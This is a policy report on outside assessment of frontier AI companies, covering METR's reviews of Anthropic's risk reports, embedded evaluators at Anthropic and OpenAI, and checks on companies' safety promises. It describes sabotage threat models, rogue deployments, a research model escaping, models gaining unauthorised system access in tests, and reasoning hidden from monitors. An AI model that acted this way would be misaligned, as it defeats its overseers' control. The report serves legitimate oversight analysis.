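Some secrecy is reasonable. AISI summarises a proposal by its Canadian counterpart that evaluators openly state their aims and methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. For audits, Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board, and sometimes regulators, receive the full report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. The public doesn't have to see everything as long as it hears from someone who has. If the company alone decides what to remove, and the auditor can't say that something important is missing, the published version deserves little trust.

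The company should get a chance to correct factual errors before publication, and the final record should include its objections. Brundage and colleagues expect that audits will usually give companies time to fix problems before the results are published. This is good for safety, but findings may then be left out of the report, and readers may not be able to tell whether the company had no problems or fixed them just before publication. The report should list what the auditors originally found and what the company did about it.

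A bad finding also needs consequences that the company cannot waive, such as a delayed release, a penalty, a lost government contract or higher insurance premiums. Without any of these, an audit informs people without restraining the company. Findings should also expire. Brundage and colleagues want each one tied to a particular version of the model and its safeguards, and withdrawn automatically when either changes in an important way. AI companies change both so often that an annual audit may be out of date for most of the year.

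### Internal audit and the Boeing 737 MAX

Many large companies have an internal audit department that checks the work of other departments and usually answers to the board. Its staff are still company employees, and Brundage and colleagues consider them too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance, even when the company calls them "independent".

An external auditor would still be much worse off without internal auditors. Internal auditors are there all year, know where the records are, and can catch a problem while it is still small. Before the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert and on-call staff let the evaluation continue. An internal auditor could routinely sample such alerts and trace what happened to each. The external auditor could then repeat some of that work to find out whether it was honest, and spend the remaining time on things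 the internal team had missed or avoided.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of an external auditor relying too much on a company's own checks. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Brundage and colleagues, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees assigned to represent the FAA's interests reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers who wanted to keep to the schedule often overruled the technical experts.

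In 2020, Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections. Even without a similar law, an AI auditor can ask the internal team for every concern that management overruled and independently investigate a sample of them.

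## Comparing the outside assessments of 2025 and 2026

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR repeatedly checked Anthropic's arguments that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It agreed with the conclusion each time but generally became less satisfied with the evidence. Meanwhile, its access grew from documents and a single staff interview to a team working inside the company. OpenAI began a narrower version of that arrangement in November 2026.

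### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice, in case its Responsible Scaling Policy later required one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or hiding a weakness in code.

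For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted draft of the risk report, a parallel review by one of its own teams, and sample data from its alignment tests. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. For example, METR asked whether anyone had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, and whether training had penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The question about reasoning matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may simply stop writing them down.

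Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. That an outside question led a developer to correct its beliefs about its own training is a strong point in favour of these reviews.

METR had less success in checking the other answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, its internal messaging system, and let METR contact people privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account roughly matched the checklist. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing went into each model.

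Anthropic asked METR to comment on its redactions too. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and reasonable, and it agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might reason about bad aims "instinctually", without writing anything a monitor could catch. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some.

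METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was more critical of the evidence. To show the model's limits, Anthropic had reported that none of 16 staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR noticed in Anthropic's system card that five of the 16 had originally called this likely or already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

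Anthropic said it made four of its five cuts to the public version to protect intellectual property, and the other for public safety. METR accepted all five, though it thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems, and that the model's true score was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that score and slightly more worried about undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

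METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but its confidence depended partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer in March could reasonably rely on that track record, but a developer can't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

In May 2026 METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and called the evidence "inadequate". Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and counted one missing answer as negative. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to do all of it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests and because there were no public reports of the model automating a major field of research.

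METR published two versions of this review. One covers the report as METR first received it, and the other reflects Anthropic's planned changes. METR recommended the original version, which shows what it found before Anthropic fixed anything.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

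The two judgments are compatible because a misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if it is also able to, and if nobody stops it. As a rough formula:

risk = P(dangerous aims) × P(able to cause a catastrophe) × P(nobody stops it)

Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities are 10%, 1% and 50%. The risk is then 0.05%, or one in 2,000, even though a 10% chance of dangerous aims does not come close to ruling them out. If a later model's greater ability raised the second probability to 50% and nothing else changed, the risk would be 2.5%, or one in 40.

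Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claimed that severe unknown misalignment across a model's behaviour was very unlikely, that models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that safeguards would probably limit several kinds of harm. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Its review is therefore not an endorsement of Anthropic's safety work, and the reassurance it offers will weaken as the models become more capable.

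Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public report, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a more serious problem than the 2025 redactions, which METR had thought fair, because the public report made a safeguard look better than it was. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions to the review.

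Two weeks later METR published a much deeper investigation, for which Anthropic had shared a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings don't conflict, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a company that misses the warning has less time to prepare.

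On the same day, METR published its separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with most of the best evidence redacted. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least showed readers where the gaps were. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Full publication might therefore have made the disagreement public without settling it.

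In 2025 METR saw a modest amount of information, and Anthropic withheld little of it from the public. By November 2026 METR had seen far more, but the public had to take much more on trust. Legislators who want assessors to have deep access should expect this trade-off and decide in advance who else will see the full assessment.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR also tried assessing several companies at once. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. The report examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

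METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It then wrote a private report for each company. METR needed each company's approval to disclose its non-public information, but the companies could not block the public report. They saw a draft of it a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

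METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The companies' safeguards had weaknesses that a badly behaved agent might have exploited. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

METR could examine unreleased models because it assessed companies rather than products, and did so on a fixed date rather than at a launch. The Hugging Face incident two months later mostly involved an unreleased model, which is a good reason to repeat the assessment. METR wants the whole industry to adopt periodic assessments of this kind.

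The report is less useful for comparing companies, because METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons on capabilities or safety. A legislator can't tell from it whether one of the four companies is far behind the others, which is the kind of problem a minimum standard is meant to address. Since any participant could leave silently, readers also can't tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. METR explicitly mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it admits was subjective.

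### How evaluators moved inside the companies

Embedding began with "We Must Pace the Frontier," an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in September 2026, and Gyges quotes its main passage. Amodei called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei described this access as the key step in verifying any promise to slow development, and committed Anthropic to providing it without waiting for competitors.

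Sam Altman pledged the same access at OpenAI on September 12, according to Mowshowitz. By then the details of the Hugging Face incident were public, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to show that it would allow outside scrutiny.

Under the terms Anthropic announced on October 15, outsiders would see evidence that the company was unwilling to publish, and would publish reasoned conclusions about it. Six METR staff received access close to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company also gave them equipment and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

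This was a real improvement on METR's October 20 review, which METR had agreed to under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto. METR can now disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited publication rights, so METR's terms don't apply across the whole programme.

An evaluator needs more than access to be useful. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic's models, pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Six people can't read everything in a company that size, so access to the building won't help them much if they don't know where to look.

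### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on November 16. It gave each a different job:

- **Apollo Research** is testing four claims about subversion of the company's control: that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is using its own software to monitor and debug training. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings.
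- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that the company's own tests missed. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Within its agreed scope, METR can set its own priorities and change its methods as it learns, which is important when nobody knows what the faults look like. Apollo's scope is wider, because its four claims cover stages from training to everyday internal use, and it has more time than Transluce to test them.

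Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. The strictest restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it can examine at least one.

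That restriction would be a serious flaw in a permanent arrangement. An assessor under these terms could have found the problem behind the Hugging Face incident and been unable to tell the public. The board committee would have known, which is better than nobody knowing, but legislators would not have.

OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Apollo Research insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, allow OpenAI to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. A delay is reasonable while a company fixes a flaw that others could exploit. For other findings, the delay should have a short, fixed limit, or the report may be published after the model is no longer in use.

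Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule sensibly guards against publishing employees' mistakes and gossip, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish the information that a company is least likely to have written down.

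| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Interpretability researchers | METR researchers | Transluce staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Duration | Continuing, from October 2026 | Four months | Continuing collaboration | Two planned assessments | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and staff | Models' inner workings | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
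| Scope | Risk assessment across the company | Subversion of control | Monitoring and debugging of training | Misbehaviour in one training run, then monitors | Quality of internal alignment tests |
| Funding | No payment; METR accepts free access and usage | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire | No payment; METR accepts free access and usage | No payment; OpenAI covers computing |
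| Redaction | Narrow cuts, which METR can disclose | Confidential material; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential material | Confidential material | Non-public material; Transluce can disclose a significant effect |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports; OpenAI can request a delay | Some findings; OpenAI can request a delay | Independent; OpenAI can request a delay | One report, on released models only; OpenAI can request a delay |

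### Placing them on the assurance scale

METR's early reviews of Anthropic are at AAL-1, the lowest level on the AAL scale, because METR asked good questions but mostly had to trust Anthropic's answers. The October 2026 review of misalignment is at the bottom of AAL-1 or just below it, because its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report.

The Frontier Risk Report is a strong AAL-1 assessment. METR ran its own tests on internal models at four companies, but relied on the companies for most of its information about their monitoring. It assessed each company over about a month and had no power to inspect whatever it chose.

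METR's embedded team at Anthropic is the closest to AAL-2, which calls for months of work, samples of records and interviews across the company. The team's terms make that level possible, but whether it gets there depends on how it works, for instance whether it repeats Anthropic's tests and picks its own samples. The heavy redactions in November don't lower the level, since AAL measures the assessor's grounds for confidence, but they make the level harder for others to confirm.

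Apollo's pilot at OpenAI has some AAL-2 features, including its length and its range of evidence, but OpenAI selects much of that evidence. The pilot could support fairly confident findings about subversion but would provide very little evidence about, say, biological weapons. METR's work at OpenAI examines a single training run in depth. As assessments of the company, both are therefore AAL-1. So is Transluce's six-week pilot, which Transluce presents as a first step towards a fuller assessment in early 2027. Goodfire's work doesn't really fit on the scale, because it mostly helps OpenAI improve its models rather than giving outsiders assurance about them. Mowshowitz's view that it looks a lot like contract work seems right.

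An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, states that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. People who now call its work an audit are claiming more for it than METR did in that post.

Better access may not be enough to reach a higher level. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. METR has proposed that assessors concentrate on alignment, control of internal agents and the acceleration of research, which would at least give companies a common set of questions to answer.

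### OpenAI's pledge and its pilot

OpenAI did not deliver what Altman had promised. Transluce said in its announcement that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

Access to Slack matters because messages can show who objected, what people knew at the time and which warning nobody followed up, while a formal document records what the company decided. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI staff had noticed parts of the problem without connecting them. An assessor who could search their messages might have connected them, though perhaps not with six weeks and no reason to search.

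OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, argued that the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for checking particular safety claims. This argument has some merit, because an assessor with a well-chosen question and the right records can learn more than one with staff-level access but no plan. OpenAI also has reason to worry about security. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

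But these arguments support a narrower promise than the one Altman made. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which he finds plausible, but did not mention the September pledge. He sees this as an apparent retreat and hopes the pilot will lead to something better. He also reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. The planned follow-up with Transluce, with "broader and deeper" access, will be an early test of whether the pilot is a retreat or a first step.

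### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited the banking industry as a precedent for embedding, and Anthropic later likened METR's team to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges calls the comparison "a malicious lie". That goes much too far, since nothing in the essay or the terms shows an intent to deceive, but several of his objections are good.

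The first is about personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. He also points out that Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, used to fund the organisation from which METR grew, and also funded a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and was one of the four main authors of the 2025 sabotage report that METR reviewed.

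METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts free access and usage from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it is unlikely to need any one company's free usage to survive. That total doesn't show how independent the donors are, and it doesn't replace a published check of conflicts by someone outside METR. Gyges recommends such a check, which would cost very little given how much it could settle.

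METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, which is the best evidence against the charge that it can't criticise those it has ties to. However, METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the Frontier Risk Report, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. Its ties may therefore have softened its criticism in ways that readers can't measure.

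Gyges also objects that METR, which told the press it has about 35 employees, is far too small to check a company with thousands. This is true if "check" means watching everything, but an assessor can still do a lot by sampling, and sometimes merely by asking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In July the company disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic discovered its mistake because it was preparing to show its work to METR, which had not yet found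 anything itself.

The objection about power is the strongest, and it has no good answer. A bank can't dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their findings. Examiners work for the state, and their agencies can order a bank to change its conduct. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR can publish its complaints but can't stop a training run or a release. Gyges points out that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond publication. The banking comparison fairly describes where METR's staff sit and what they can read, but it misdescribes their authority, so legislators should not accept it as a reason to think that supervision already exists.

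### When employees talk to assessors

OpenAI's disputed dismissal of researchers accused of sharing information with METR may discourage other employees from speaking to assessors, whatever the truth of the case. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, even from an assessor it has invited in, but an employee who notices a fault and isn't sure whether they are allowed to mention it will probably say nothing.

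OpenAI's rules for the pilot make it clearer which employees may talk to Apollo, but not much safer for others to do so. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning could therefore do so only with the company's knowledge. Anthropic's 2025 arrangement was better in this respect because METR could contact volunteers privately, although it managed to interview only one.

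A workable rule would name the assessors employees may discuss safety with, list the few subjects that remain off limits, and protect anyone who follows it from retaliation. The company could still check a report for secrets before publication without needing to know who had spoken to the assessors.

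## Checking whether companies kept their promises

OpenAI's embedded assessors got less access than Sam Altman had pledged, and outsiders could tell because the pledge was recent, public and fairly specific. Most promises by AI companies are harder to check, because a company may have kept one without telling anyone or rewritten it before it was due.

### A procedure and four cases

1. Copy out the promise as the company first made it, from an archive if the page has since changed.
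2. Date it, and note which models it covered and any conditions.
3. Decide what would count as keeping it before looking at what the company did.
4. Look for public evidence, such as system cards, outside reviews and the company's own admissions.
5. Choose a verdict: kept, broken, disputed or impossible to check.

Step 3 matters most, because a reader who starts with the company's explanation will usually find it reasonable. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies, describes several cases that readers can practise on. The table adds Altman's pledge to these cases.

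| Promise | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025: no release of a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty | A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. It argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model | Broken, unless the framework already exempted coding models |
| OpenAI: extra safeguards against misalignment for any model rated "High" in cybersecurity | In February 2026 it gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating but conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It called the rule ambiguous | Disputed |
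| Google: new risk tests after "a material increase in performance" | An updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first relied on its old tests, then mentioned additional ones | Impossible to check |
| Altman, September 2026: "employee-like access" for outside evaluators | OpenAI's November pilot gave much less | Not kept so far |

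OpenAI argued that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both thought the rule was clear. No one was responsible for settling the dispute before release. California already required large developers to follow their published frameworks by then, so the Attorney General could at least have asked OpenAI about its compliance.

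A promise that is "impossible to check" may still have been kept. Google, for example, may well have tested Deep Think properly. But a promise that outsiders can never check should not reassure them, and legislators should give it very little weight.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The best-studied promises are eight commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* called the promises "a critical step toward developing responsible AI".

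Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They then searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. A company got a point if it had published enough to show that it had done the thing in question. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately, and the team discussed any disagreements. The two agreed only 75.6% of the time, mostly because the commitments were so vague. (What would prove that a company had "protected children"?)

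The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum. IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50% each, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, and Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI 37% each. Apple scored 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

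| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that made neither passed automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Very broad wording |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
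| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights has the model. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this area, and the whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in their main text and full marks in their detailed table. The area ranks lowest on both averages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%.

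These scores measure published evidence, and only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A zero for weight security therefore means that outsiders could not check it, and companies have some reason not to describe their security measures. Still, at least one company earned each of the points for weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping anyone steal their weights. The scoring was also generous in some cases. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

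The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything, since a company gets the point for an action even if it would have done it without signing. For example, every company reported its model's capabilities, which also advertises the model. Wang and colleagues recommend asking companies to report publicly, six months after signing, what they did for each commitment.

The scope of the promises causes another problem. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then available. A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have released model after model without the promise ever applying. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, which is sensible but may hold some of the first signatories to more than they promised.

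### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is newer and covers more than promises. The summer edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best against fixed standards, and could weight the indicators as they liked. A company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas.

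| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Small changes deserve little attention because the institute added two indicators to this edition, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C, for example, may partly reflect these differences.

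An obvious objection to the Index is that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, chose both the indicators and the judges. Companies score points on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A very careful company could still think the statement was a bad idea.

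Both indicators belong to the area of information sharing. Dropping that area and averaging the published letter grades for the other five doesn't change the order of the top four companies or of the bottom three. The institute's choices may have affected the grades, but they don't explain why Anthropic ranks above xAI. The objection is stronger against the grades themselves, because whether the best company in the industry deserves a C+ or an A- depends on how safe a company ought to be, and the institute has strong views about that.

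The Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a danger threshold came close. Anthropic and OpenAI now instead endorse the option of a pause that would start only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Nobody has defined what would trigger this pause, and the promise will probably never apply, so neither company is likely to break it.

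### When a company rewrites the promise

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of every change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which makes it the easiest company to check and perhaps makes it look worse than companies that don't keep one. The log goes back to 2023 and includes cases where the company admits it fell short. In 2024, for example, it completed a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, because rushing makes the tests worse. That is a fair reason, but the company still loosened a commitment after missing it.

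Anthropic's policy required a set of protections called ASL-3, including security against theft of the weights, once a model became capable enough. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats this security had to stop. The new text, dated May 14, 2025, excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee stealing the weights for private gain. Anthropic described this as a minor revision. The change was small, but it weakened the promise in the same month that Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect.

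**The pause, February 2026.** Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, set out the differences in detail.

| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | No training or deployment without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels" | Anthropic removed this language |
| Theft of weights by a state | A requirement for Anthropic at a higher level of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
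| Automated AI research | Duties begin when a model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | Duties begin when AI can "compress two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| Reporting | System cards and reports on particular safeguards | A risk report on all public models, and some internal ones, every three to six months |

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, tests were too ambiguous to show clearly that a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, the US government had lost interest in safety rules. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A report from the think tank RAND describes the strongest level of security for weights as "currently not possible".

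Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting one could mean stopping work while competitors carried on. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it. Even so, his account of his own company's policy suggests that readers should be careful with any company's finding that a model fell just short of a threshold.

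Anthropic's promise to pause may never have been firm. A footnote in the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The first version, in 2023, had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that people easily got the impression that the commitment was binding and that Anthropic is responsible for this. One commenter replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the commitment as conditional on what other companies did. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as a breach of trust and reports that some people now think no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

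Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They prefer an honest policy to one that a company will abandon when it matters. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some internal models and explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised a serious effort to match any competitor's better ones at a comparable cost.

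The reporting is better, and the outside reviews of Anthropic would have had much less information without it, but the promise is clearly weaker. The timing of one change is also uncomfortable. On February 10, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out the entry-level threshold for automated research, which would have obliged it to make a full case that it had controlled the risk. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. Later versions strengthened the policy slightly. Version 3.1 states that Anthropic remains free to pause but does not require it to, and version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, ask for an outside review of any risk report.

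In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the existing text dated from December 2023 and that the company thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building. The company had only announced the rewrite, so nobody could yet compare the old and new wording. On September 1, OpenAI was still using the existing framework when it rated Astra "Critical".

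The interim rules were stricter in practice, but they came only after a failure. OpenAI had not been monitoring the research model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. It now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning on every model at least as capable as Sol, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Some outsiders doubted that OpenAI had the staff to carry out the rules. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

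### Costly steps that no law required

Companies have weakened some of their promises, but they have also done expensive safety work that nobody forced them to do. This makes voluntary safety work harder to dismiss as public relations.

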